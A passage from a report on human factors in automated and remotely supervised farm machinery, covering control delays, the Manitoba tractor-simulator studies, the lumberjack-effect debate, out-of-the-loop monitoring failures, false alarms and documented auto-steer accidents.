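| Blended commands | A fraction of a second while steering | The path, and how far the robot is limiting the commands | The whole of each intervention |

In the vineyard simulation, a control delay of 8 seconds added only about two minutes to a job of about six hours. But the simulation measured only lost time and did not include obstacles. A robot travelling at 0.9 metres per second covers 7.2 metres in 8 seconds. If it were 10 degrees off course, it would drift 1.25 metres sideways before a correction arrived. The vine stems and posts in KTH's test vineyard stood about 2.8 metres apart, so a robot 1 metre wide would have only 0.9 metres to spare on each side and would hit a stem or post.

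The controls can also add delay. To remove hand tremor, Udekwe and Seyyedhasani smooth the hand controller's readings with S_t = αy_{t−1} + (1 − α)S_{t−1}, where y is the measured position and S the smoothed one. With their example value of α = 0.02, the readings behind each smoothed value have an average age of 1/α, or 50 samples. If the controller sent 90 samples a second, the arm would follow the hand about half a second late, even if the connection added no delay.

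With blended commands, the robot can calculate k on board, so it can limit commands near a mapped hazard even when the connection is slow. The operator still needs a fast connection to steer around anything that isn't on the map. The display should show the current value of k. Otherwise, an operator whose joystick stops having an effect may think the connection has failed.

The operator's time varies the most. With waypoints 20 metres apart, a robot moving at 0.9 metres per second needs a new one every 22 seconds. If placing it takes 3 seconds, the operator is busy for about 14 per cent of the time. The load could be lower still if the operator helped only with difficult targets. If half of the simulated vineyard's 30 targets were difficult and each took 50 seconds, a person would work the arm for 12.5 minutes, compared with more than six hours of direct teleoperation. To achieve that saving,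 the robot would have to drive, search and treat the easy targets on its own, and its camera would have to see behind the leaves.

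## What tests show about awareness as automation increases

An operator who places a waypoint every 22 seconds spends less time on the robot than one who holds a joystick, but may know less about what it is doing. Researchers at the University of Manitoba tested this trade-off on a simulated tractor and air seeder. Others have tested it outside farming, mostly with students and occasionally with pilots, air traffic controllers or nuclear operators. In most of these tests, automation helped while it worked. Researchers still disagree about whether a higher degree of automation leaves people worse off when it fails.

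### The Manitoba tractor simulator

Bashiri and Mann seated 30 university students in a real tractor cab, with a curved screen ahead showing the field and two monitors behind showing the seeder. The students were 18 to 25 years old and had driven tractors for an average of 7.7 years. Most came from farm families, according to their companion paper on the same experiment, *Heart Rate Variability in Response to Task Automation in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Bashiri and Mann, 2014).

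A display in the cab showed the state of the seeder. At random times the simulator introduced a fault, such as a wrong pressure or a blockage, and the student had to correct it. Half the students steered by hand and half had automatic steering. Each student worked for 12 minutes at each of five levels of help, in an order that varied so that practice would not favour any one level.

The levels of automation were unaided work and the four stages of the earlier tool-pressure example. At the first three stages, a flashing box appeared around any reading as soon as it left its acceptable range.

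Reaction time was the time between when a fault appeared and when an adjustment began. An error was a missed or mistimed adjustment, an adjustment in the wrong direction, or a change to the wrong setting.

| Level of help | Mean reaction time | Mean errors per student | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 s | 0.63 | 19 |
| Highlights the fault | 2.25 s | 1.30 | 39 |
| Names the fault | 1.58 s | 1.13 | 34 |
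| Recommends a remedy | 1.46 s | 1.10 | 33 |
| Corrects the fault itself | 0.66 s | 0.03 | 1 |

The last column multiplies each mean by 30 students. The totals add up to the 126 errors that Bashiri and Mann counted.

### What the reaction times and errors mean

At the highest level, the computer made the adjustment, so the 0.66 seconds is not a human reaction time. Bashiri and Mann had expected a figure close to zero, and they attribute the delay to the simulator's computer and its input and output boards. The single error at this level is just as uninformative about people, because the students had almost nothing to do.

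Among the other four levels, highlighting a fault made no significant difference to reaction time, but naming the fault or recommending a remedy saved about half a second compared with unaided work. A seeder travelling at 10 km/h covers about 1.6 metres in the 0.58 seconds that a recommendation saved. The errors matter more to a farmer than the reaction times, because a student who turned a setting the wrong way and took a minute to notice would have sown 167 metres badly at that speed.

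The students made significantly more errors at each of the three middle levels of automation than they did unaided. According to the paper's abstract, reaction time and errors "both decreased as the automation level increased", but the claim about errors holds only because the students no longer did the task at the highest level.

Bashiri and Mann suggest that differences between individuals were mainly responsible, since some students made many errors and others none. This explanation is weak because every student worked at every level of automation, so a careless student would have added errors to the unaided total as well as to the others.

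Of the 126 errors, 62 were missed or mistimed adjustments, 58 were adjustments in the wrong direction and only 6 involved the wrong setting. Messages such as "Increase the tool pressure" should prevent wrong-direction errors, but they did not reduce them by a statistically significant amount. The students may have reacted to the flashing box before reading the message, or they may have confused the controls after only 15 minutes of training. Bashiri deposited the experiment's data with his doctoral thesis, so other researchers could look for the cause.

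Students who steered by hand made 76 errors and those with automatic steering made 50, but with 15 students in each group, the difference was not significant. Most of the difference came from one of the five levels, in which the display named the fault. At that level, the manual group averaged 1.8 errors per student and the automatic group 0.47, or about 27 errors against 7 in total. Automatic steering may have given students time to read and interpret the message. At the other four levels combined, the manual group made about 49 errors and the automatic group about 43.

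Reaction times also differed only slightly between the groups, averaging 1.96 seconds with manual steering and 1.71 with automatic when the highest level is left out. This difference was again not significant. The paper also gives averages of 1.01 and 0.67 seconds over all five levels. These cannot be simple averages, because four levels averaging 1.96 seconds and a fifth at about 0.66 would give 1.70, not 1.01. The logarithmic transformation used in the analysis may explain them, but the four-level figures are safer to use.

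Bashiri and Mann describe only faults in the seeder. They report no case in which a flashing box failed to appear, a message named the wrong fault or the computer failed to correct a setting. The experiment therefore cannot show how well an operator recovers when the automation itself fails, including how quickly, if at all, a student who had learned to wait for the box would notice that it was missing.

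### Awareness, workload and heart rate

*Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness* (Bashiri, 2015) reports that awareness rose with the level of automation, then fell at the highest level to about where it had been with no automation. At the highest level, the student participants were out of the loop. Their performance was also best at that level, so a manufacturer who measured only reaction times and errors would have missed the drop in awareness.

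Greater awareness did not go with fewer errors at the middle levels of automation either. Students with a flashing box or a message were more aware than those with no help but made more errors. The way Bashiri measured awareness may explain this. His measure has three components, as does the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a common questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding and attention. Such ratings measure how aware people feel, which can differ from what they know. A student could feel well informed by a message and still turn the dial the wrong way.

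Automatic steering affected only one component, the situation's demand on the students' attention. Demand lowers the overall awareness score, so reducing it should help a little. This result is more favourable than the one for full automation of the seeder, probably because the students still had the seeder to manage. If both the steering and the seeder are automated, the operator may have no such task left.

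Full automation of the seeder also reduced average mental workload by 18 per cent. The students rated their workload after each block on a scale that covers attention, visual demand, stress, time pressure and interference between tasks. Students who reported a higher workload tended to react more slowly (r = 0.52), and those who reacted more slowly tended to make more errors (r = 0.48). These correlations do not show that lower workload improves an operator's performance. If they include the highest level of automation, where workload was low and the computer did the work, part of the relationship reflects the computer's performance.

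Heart measurements were less consistent. Of the 15 measures that Bashiri and Mann calculated, five changed with the level of help, and some of those conflicted. The ratio of the longest gap between heartbeats to the shortest rose from 1.58 to 1.67 as help increased, which they interpret as lower workload. But the shortest gap mostly became shorter, which suggests the reverse. A widely used measure, the variation in heart rate at about 0.1 hertz, could not distinguish the four levels at which students had something to do. An adaptive tractor that relied on this measure would have little basis for deciding when to give work back to the operator.

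### The lumberjack effect

The Manitoba students never had to take over from failed automation, but people in other experiments did. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They found that a higher degree improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the analogy as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

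To combine such different experiments, the 2014 team converted everything to ranks:

1. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation. Manual work ranked lowest. A system ranked higher if it automated a later stage, or automated the same stage more fully.
2. They ranked the results, but only where a difference was statistically significant. Systems that did not differ significantly shared a rank.
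3. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, using Kendall's tau. It is 1 if every step up in automation brings a better result, −1 if every step brings a worse one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.
4. They averaged the correlations from all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

When no two systems share a degree of automation, the calculation is:

τ = (C − D) / √[n(n − t)]

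Here n is the number of pairs of systems, C the number of pairs in which the more automated system did better, D the number in which it did worse, and t the number of ties. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and the most automated one does better than the other two, which tie. Then n = 3, C = 2, D = 0 and t = 1, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

The Manitoba experiment was not among the 18, but the same method can be applied to its results. For reaction time, the more automated level did better in eight of the ten pairs and tied in two, which gives a τ of 0.89. For errors, it did better in four pairs, worse in three and tied in three, so τ is only 0.12. Without the highest level, τ for errors becomes −0.71. Whether automation helped these students therefore depends on the measure and on whether the computer's own work is counted.

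The meta-analysis gave these averages:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p, one-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.509 | <0.001 |
| Main task, after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | 0.291 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
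| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

"Returning to manual control" means that the person took over the automation's task after it had worked reliably and then broken down completely. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance with more automation, and three found no relationship. Three of the nine also measured performance on a secondary task after the breakdown, and the average correlation for that task was zero.

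The benefit is much better established than the drawback. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. This choice is defensible because the team had stated its predictions, but two-tailed tests would roughly double the values, and only the result for the main task with working automation would stay below 0.05. Part of that result is also due to the machine, as with the 0.66 seconds in Manitoba, because the experiments measured the person and the automation together.

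The awareness figure includes experiments that asked people what they knew about the situation. It also includes experiments where the team inferred low awareness from behaviour, such as following a wrong recommendation without noticing the error. Such behaviour overlaps with poor handling of failures, so the negative results for awareness and failure handling are not fully independent.

Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A significant delay of half a second counts the same as a significant delay of ten minutes, and a large difference in a very small experiment may count as a tie. The correlation of −0.337 therefore suggests that recovery gets worse with more automation, but it does not measure by how many seconds.

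### Between analysing a fault and choosing an action

The 2014 team also looked for the degree of automation at which the drawbacks become serious. They separately analyzed six experiments that compared automating information analysis with automating action selection. On the seeder, this is the step from reporting "Error: tool pressure" to advising "Increase the tool pressure". In these six experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a return to manual control.

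The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine chooses the action for them. A person who only follows recommendations has less need to keep track of the situation than one who has to choose the action. The researchers did not find a safe middle level of automation. They advised that where recovering from failures matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

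The figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. According to the team's table, only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Members of the team ran both. Excluding these two experiments weakens the overall average correlation from −0.34 to −0.17. The average for the remaining seven is not significantly different from zero (t = −1.2, calculated from the published correlations). The boundary may be real, but other laboratories would need to reproduce it before a designer could rely on it.

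In the Manitoba simulator, awareness kept rising across this boundary, when the display recommended a remedy, and dropped only when the computer made the adjustment itself. This does not refute the meta-analysis, whose boundary concerns performance after a breakdown, but it suggests that a recommendation the operator must carry out by hand harms awareness less than an automatic correction. A seeder that recommends a depth may keep its operator involved, as long as they consider the recommendation before accepting it.

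### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson, one of the examiners of Bashiri's thesis, became a leading critic of the lumberjack effect. With Gyrd Skraaning he objected that most of the evidence came from students doing tasks that they had learned in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. They list the correlations from those four and add a result of their own:

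| Participants | Main task, automation working | Main task, after returning to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own specialism | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, in a futuristic scenario | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators (their own result) | 0 | Not measured | 1 |

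Neither half of the lumberjack effect appears consistently in this table. But a zero means only that no difference was statistically significant, and the first experiment had just six participants. Only the air traffic controllers had to return to manual control. The table therefore shows that researchers had done little to test the effect on experienced people, and it is weak evidence that the effect doesn't affect them.

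*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a fuller test in a simulator that reproduced a whole nuclear control room. Eight licensed crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the work, a valve failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction was that it would fall. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

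Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve that failed was part of the plant and the procedure system kept working. They argued that a system that helps people manage faults should not make them worse at it, and might make them better. In their view, a proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable, or had it recommend a wrong step or fail to report the state of the valve.

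This objection is persuasive, and the record of the experiment supports it. The earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning lists what appears to be the same experiment under performance with working automation and leaves the column for a return to manual control blank. The 2020 paper treats task performance as performance after a failure. Both descriptions are defensible because the plant had failed and the automation had not, but only a failure of the automation tests the lumberjack prediction. Wickens and colleagues also note that the study had no separate measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

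They also questioned the measure of awareness, which was based on crews' ratings of how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a seeder operator could know that seed flow matters without knowing that unit 14 has stopped. The result may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant as well as awareness of its current state.

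The crews' own opinions were closer to the lumberjack prediction, as they reported more problems with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not change. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more because the questions directly addressed the subject of the dispute. The ratings cannot establish that the crews would have recovered badly, but they are a reason to test recovery.

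Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, an experiment with eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. The experiment detected the increase in awareness, but it could easily have missed a smaller decline in failure handling.

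Tao, a nuclear engineering researcher, found the opposite effect on awareness in another nuclear experiment, which compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. More automation improved performance and lowered workload, but also lowered awareness. The conflicting results may depend on the procedures and on how each experiment measured awareness, since the difference between laboratory and nuclear tasks doesn't fully explain them.

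### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears if we separate faults in the machine from faults in the automation that monitors or controls it. In both the Manitoba and the 2020 nuclear experiments, the machine developed a fault while the automation kept working. Operators' awareness rose as automation increased, although in Manitoba it fell again when the computer took over completely. Most of the evidence that operators recover worse with more automation comes from experiments in which the automation itself failed.

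When a seeder unit blocks and the flow sensor sounds an alarm, only the machine has failed, and more automation should help the operator deal with the blockage faster. If the sensor reports a healthy flow despite the blockage, the automation has failed too, and an operator who has relied on the sensor all day may do worse than one who has been looking behind the seeder. A manufacturer can truthfully claim that automation speeds up the response to a blockage that sets off the alarm without having tested how operators do when the sensor misses one.

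It is unknown whether experienced operators would do as badly as students in the second case. Experience might help them notice a problem without an alarm, but years of reliable automation might also lead them to stop checking. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked evidence from real operators in complex workplaces, and they say whether the effect applies there is an open question.

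Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that the degree of automation is a useful scale for designers. They cite an American aviation report in which several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot's features in many ways. They also describe a drilling workshop at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

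Tractors raise the same difficulty because an operator can automate the steering and the seeder to different degrees. The 2014 method avoids this by ranking systems only when one clearly automates more than the other, and none of its 18 experiments included an ambiguous comparison. A designer can use the scale for a single task, such as controlling depth, but not to predict how aware the operator of a whole tractor will be.

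The correlations are not enough to decide how much to automate, even for one task. A designer needs to compare the routine benefit with the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, automatic depth correction is worth $4 an hour in better-placed seed. When it fails, an operator who has relied on it takes 40 minutes longer to notice than one who sets the depth by hand. A 12-metre seeder at 10 km/h covers 8 hectares in that time, so at a loss of $75 a hectare the delay costs $600. Automatic correction is then worthwhile only if it fails less than once in 150 hours. The result depends most on the 40-minute delay, which neither side of the dispute has measured for a seeder.

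### Testing recovery on a farm machine

The University of Aberdeen's *Situation awareness in tractors* describes a newer online survey that asked British farmers what they need to be aware of when driving. They listed the systems in the cab, the state of the implement and the surrounding conditions, as well as personal requirements. Blind spots and fatigue made it harder to stay aware. The survey did not test how automation changes any of this, but it shows that the Manitoba display covered only part of the job, since a student could have known every reading on it without noticing a person beside the tractor.

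In *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Nunoo (2025) at Manitoba evaluated awareness with two displays for supervisors of driverless machines, one of which combined graphical indicators with live video. The experiment compared displays rather than degrees of automation, so it does not show how awareness changes as automation increases.

A test of recovery could use the Manitoba simulator, changed only so that the automation misses a blockage after perhaps an hour of reliable operation. The researchers would time how long the operator took to notice and record what they did next. They would also need to ask what the operator knew about the seeder before the blockage occurred, because someone who has found the fault may remember being more alert than they were.

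Each operator can be surprised only once, because after the first missed blockage they will start checking. The researchers would therefore need a separate group for each of the five levels, whereas Bashiri and Mann put the same people through all five. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference between two groups (0.8 standard deviations) would require about 26 operators in each, or 130 for five levels. Comparing only the two most important levels, a recommended adjustment and an automatic one, would take 52 experienced seeder operators, whom a manufacturer could recruit through its dealers outside the sowing season.

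## How supervisors lose track of a machine and what goes wrong

People who supervise a reliable machine gradually check it less. They also understand less of what they see, because they are watching the work instead of doing it. When a fault occurs, they notice it late and respond based on an outdated understanding of the machine's state. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and most of the evidence for it comes from process plants, cockpits and laboratories. The farm examples in this section are invented, except for the accidents, which have named sources.

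### From reliable automation to a late response

Supervisors check less partly because people cannot keep watching something that hardly changes. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could do this effectively for only about half an hour. She added that operators do not monitor automation well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A seeder supervisor could likewise tap "flow normal" on a phone every 15 minutes without noticing the actual flow.

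Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model that predicts where people look:

P = S − E + X + V

P is the tendency to look at a place. S is how strongly the place attracts the eye, E is the effort of looking there, X is how much the person expects to see something new, and V is the value of the task that looking there serves. For a driver in the cab, watching the seeder behind has a high value, but turning round takes effort, and every hour without a blockage makes the driver expect one less. According to the model, people rarely look at displays that change little and sit at the edge of their view, even if they consider them important.

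Watching passively also weakens understanding. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from coded knowledge. They compared different levels of human control and measured how people made decisions after the system failed. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions, and the level of control strongly affected how much awareness people lost. They concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

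Their experiment links awareness to slow decisions but does not prove that one causes the other. Wickens expresses the same reservation about the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect. As a mechanism, he suggests that people remember what they have done better than what they have watched. An operator who has turned the depth dial six times in a morning is likely to remember where the soil changed, while a supervisor who watched the seeder make the same changes may not.

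The person who takes over therefore starts with old information. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, and a list of current readings cannot replace these. A supervisor who opens an alert on a phone has not had this time to prepare.

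Rarer checks and weaker understanding combine to lengthen the delay. Suppose a supervisor checks the seeder every T minutes, and each check has a probability q of revealing a fault that has set off no alarm. On average, half an interval passes before the first check, and each check that misses the fault adds a whole interval. The mean delay is:

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2)

In the first week, the supervisor checks every 5 minutes and would spot the fault nine times out of ten, so the mean delay is about 3 minutes. After a trouble-free month, they check every 40 minutes and would spot it half the time, which raises the delay to 60 minutes. A 12-metre seeder at 10 km/h sows 0.6 hectares in the first case and 12 in the second. Checking less often would by itself have raised the delay to only 24 minutes. (All these inputs are invented.)

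### What tractor drivers need to track

*Thinking Ahead of the Tractor* (Irwin, Caruso and Tone, 2019) reports the British survey mentioned earlier, in which 57 farmers answered seven open-ended questions. The farmers listed the cab systems, the implement, the surroundings and their own condition as things to track. A University of Aberdeen checklist leaflet (2019) based on the survey also includes a mental map of the land and its obstacles, and the effects of stress.

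The farmers' answers suggested that lack of knowledge and failure to think ahead impair awareness, as do blind spots and fatigue. These factors affect different levels of awareness. A blind spot stops a driver from perceiving a person beside the wheel, while a driver who lacks knowledge may see an unusual reading without understanding it. Failure to think ahead affects projection, as when a driver sees the ground getting wetter but does not consider the next pass.

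A phone app can transmit readings from the cab and some from the implement, but it does not provide the mental map of the field that a supervisor gains from driving it for years. A contractor supervising a machine there for the first time may not know that the dark patch on the video is a soft hollow.

The survey recorded what farmers believe about their own awareness, so it cannot show how often each factor leads to an accident. Farmers also could not report what they never noticed. Designers can still use the farmers' list to test a remote display by asking how the supervisor would find out about each item.

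### Unnoticed implement faults

A controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. For instance, a seeder's depth controller may push harder as mud builds up on the seeding units. The depth reading stays at 40 millimetres, so a supervisor who looks only at depth sees nothing wrong until the controller reaches its maximum pressure.

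Bainbridge proposes that the automation also monitor the variables for unusual movements. On the seeder, this means adding an alarm on the pressure the controller applies to the existing alarm on depth. Suppose the pressure starts at 100 bar and rises by 25 bar an hour towards a limit of 160. The depth cannot begin to drift before 144 minutes, but an alarm at 130 bar would sound after 72 minutes. The operator would have over an hour to clean the units before any seed went in too shallow.

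This follows from how controllers work, but this report cites no field trial of such an alarm to support it. Hard, dry soil also raises the pressure, which could cause false alarms. Comparing each unit with its neighbours would avoid many of these, because dry soil usually affects several units together, but it could miss mud that built up evenly on all of them.

### Confusion about the active mode

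A machine has modes when the same input has different effects depending on an earlier setting. An operator who has not touched the setting for hours can easily lose track of which mode is active, particularly if the software changed it.

An analogy from aviation is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg, which Endsley's slides on automation list as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At an assumed ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

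A seeder could have a similar fault if one box on the display accepted either a seed rate or a percentage of the rate on the farmer's map. An operator who wants 80 kilograms per hectare types 80, but the box is in percentage mode. The map specifies 120 kilograms per hectare, so the seeder sows 96, 20 per cent too much. No fault alarm will sound, because nothing on the machine is broken.

The designer can prevent this error by using separate boxes, or make it visible by displaying "96 kg/ha" before the operator confirms. The evidence for such feedback comes from other work. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlling a process by hand often noticed and corrected their own errors within seconds because they could see the results. They made the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment, where the feedback was inadequate. She also relays advice that people must know which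 tasks the computer is handling and how. On a tractor, a permanent line on the display could show who or what controls the steering, speed, depth and rate.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

After many good recommendations, an operator has little reason to examine the next one. For example, an AI decision layer may estimate soil moisture from camera images and recommend a sowing depth. If pale dust covers moist soil, the system may classify the soil as dry and recommend 60 millimetres instead of 40. An operator who has accepted every recommendation that week will probably accept this one too.

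Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She also expected operators to react more slowly when following advice than when working out an answer themselves. Following advice also gives them no practice in working out answers.

One countermeasure is to let the automation show what is needed but leave the action to the person. Wickens describes a test of this with a simulated robotic arm, based on a NASA training simulator. Participants had to guide the arm to a target past a hazard, using three camera views. They worked in one of three ways:

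- by hand, without help
- by hand, with an orange line showing how far the arm was from the correct path
- with an autopilot that followed the line.

The participants practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly. On the last of seven experimental trials, the system used wrong coordinates, which led the arm into a table. The proximity warning also failed. The researchers counted how many participants hit the table or entered the forbidden zone round the hazard.

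Performance with the autopilot was the best in the normal trials and the worst in the failed trial. The orange line also improved performance in normal trials, but made it only slightly worse when the line was wrong. People who had to move the arm themselves apparently kept watching where the arm was going, even though the line was as wrong as the autopilot's path.

This supports making an operator set the recommended depth by hand if wrong recommendations could be costly. However, the arm's error was visible on camera, whereas an operator who set the depth by hand would have to dig behind the seeder to see that the seed was 20 millimetres too deep.

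### Ignoring alarms after many false ones

An accurate sensor can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a flow sensor checks a seeding unit every minute for ten hours. It gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks when seed is flowing and detects a real blockage 95 per cent of the time. If the unit is blocked during one of the 600 checks, the sensor will give, on average, about 12 false alarms and 0.95 true ones.

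The sensor is right in 98 per cent of its checks, but 13 out of 14 alarms are false. An operator who has already walked back to a dozen units and found nothing wrong has good reason to doubt the next alarm, even though it may be real. If the operator ignores it, the cause is the earlier false alarms rather than carelessness.

Requiring two positive readings in a row cuts the false alarms to 0.24 a day. The sensor then detects 90 per cent of blockages that last long enough, and about 79 per cent of its alarms are real. The extra minute of waiting lengthens the unsown strip by 167 metres. But the calculation assumes that errors in the two readings are independent. If dust sticks to the sensor, the second reading will probably be wrong too, and the operator will still get most of the false alarms.

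According to Wickens, a warning aid helps air traffic controllers detect conflicts between aircraft when its reliability is above 75 per cent. A seeder manufacturer should not use that figure, since a sensor with 98 per cent reliability produced the poor alarms in this example. The share of alarms that turn out to be real is a better measure, and the farmer can work it out by counting.

Adding more alarms does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare events, and even suggested "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse operators. She also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. An operator can test the alarm before the day's work by covering one seed tube and confirming that the alarm sounds.

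### Taking control without understanding the situation

A supervisor may respond quickly and still make things worse. Suppose a driverless tractor stops in a wet corner and sends the alert "wheel slip". The supervisor sees level ground in the camera image and tells the tractor to continue with the seeder still in the soil. The tractor sinks to its axles. Slip had risen from 8 to 30 per cent over the previous 300 metres, and a supervisor who had known this would have raised the seeder and backed out.

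For cases where the supervisor has too little time to think, Bainbridge proposed shutting the process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. This suits a tractor, but stopping does not give the supervisor the information they missed.

The display should therefore first show recent history, such as a graph of slip, speed and depth for the last 15 minutes and a list of recent interventions. Restart commands could remain unavailable until the supervisor has opened this history. This recommendation is an inference from the control-room operators who arrived early, and it would need testing, partly because people can open a graph without reading it, just as they can fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

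### Losing manual skill

Physical skills fade without use, and Bainbridge singled out the fine judgement of how strongly to correct and when. Experienced process operators reach a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make the process overshoot and swing around it. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own corrections.

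If the GPS signal fails two hours before rain, a seeder driver who has not steered by hand for a year could weave slightly and leave an overlap of 30 centimetres between passes instead of 5. On a 12-metre seeder, the additional overlap wastes about 2 per cent of the seed and the working time.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. If a driver steers one pass in 40 by hand and overlaps it as badly as in this example, the overlap wastes only about 0.05 per cent of the field's seed. To practise, a remote supervisor would have to visit the tractor or use a simulator.

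The argument for this remedy is stronger than the evidence, since the two studies of adaptive automation mentioned earlier found no gain in manual skill. Bainbridge also warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Farms may face the same problem when drivers who learned to steer a straight line by eye retire.

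### The accident record

Few documented accidents bear directly on these failures. One happened on 21 August 2017 at Flawborough Farms, a British contract farming business. According to FarmingUK's *Footage released showing potential dangers of auto-steer* (2018), a well-trained and experienced operator was using automatic steering when the tractor hit an electricity pylon. The company's video explains that automatic steering lets the operator concentrate on the work behind the tractor, and calls this its "Achilles Heel". The operator suffered no lasting effects, but help took 15 minutes to arrive because the phone signal was poor.

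The operator was reportedly one of three people involved in accidents with automatic steering and pylons that year. This is not enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody gives how many hours tractors steered themselves. Drivers also hit power equipment for other reasons. FarmingUK reports 39 contacts with overhead lines in four weeks of the 2017 harvest, but not how many involved automatic steering.

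Farmers Weekly's undated item *What happens when you fall asleep with Autotrac* describes an operator who fell asleep and hit a pylon while pulling an air seeder with an automatically steered John Deere tractor. The story is second-hand, as the magazine introduces it with "We're told". If it is true, the steering system kept operating while the driver slept, which is a more extreme case than inattention.

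The best-documented case is a death in New Zealand on 30 March 2013. A man on his second day at Sundale Farm was cutting broccoli behind a tractor that workers controlled remotely. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Court Summary* records that he pressed the stop switch on the trailer, but the tractor sped up from about 0.3 to 6.7 km/h. He ran after it and tried to climb to the controls, but the rear wheel pulled him under.

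The company pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and the court fined it about NZ$25,000. In a media release published by Scoop, *Farm company fined over tractor death* (2014), WorkSafe's chief investigator said that the man was under the influence of alcohol and acting against instructions. He also said that the company had no routine maintenance programme, no device to restrict remote operation to low gear and no emergency stop on the trailer. In RNZ's *$25,400 fine for remote-controlled tractor fatality* (2014), he said that people must be able to stop remotely managed equipment without climbing onto it.

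The Sundale tractor had no AI decision layer, and the worker noticed the problem at once, so his death is evidence of failed controls rather than of a supervisor losing awareness. None of these cases involved a remote supervisor who missed an AI model's mistake.

Better statistics may take years. In *Analysis of Injuries Caused by Machines in Agriculture*, Sullivan, Aby and Weichelt note that national US records of fatal injuries often lack details about the machine. Shutske, Sandner and colleagues (2023) explain in their review, *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, that common risk assessment methods use past incidents to estimate probabilities, and that such data "do not yet exist" for autonomous farm machines. Research on the people involved is also sparse. Illinois Extension's *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensure safety* describes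 a review of more than 60 papers, of which only a limited number dealt with human factors.

There may be few recorded accidents because the machines are safe, because few are in use or because nobody records the cause. The available figures are not enough to tell which. Aviation has a fuller record, including a China Airlines flight, cited by Wickens, in which the crew failed to monitor engine thrust and the aircraft rolled over. That case shows that trained professionals can stop checking reliable automation. But aviation records can't be used to estimate an accident rate for tractors, which have different operators and can usually stop when something goes wrong.

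### Transparency as a remedy

Wickens proposes making automation transparent to keep its benefits while reducing the harm when it fails. A transparent display explains what the automation is doing and why, or clearly shows the raw data it is using. On a seeder, the display might show the soil readings and a camera image beside each recommended depth.

He reports a test by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore that combined two experiments with 48 people, all with air traffic control experience. They used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The ordinary radar screen showed the aircraft from above, so it did not show their heights graphically. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side. After several blocks of perfect recommendations, the software advised a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another.

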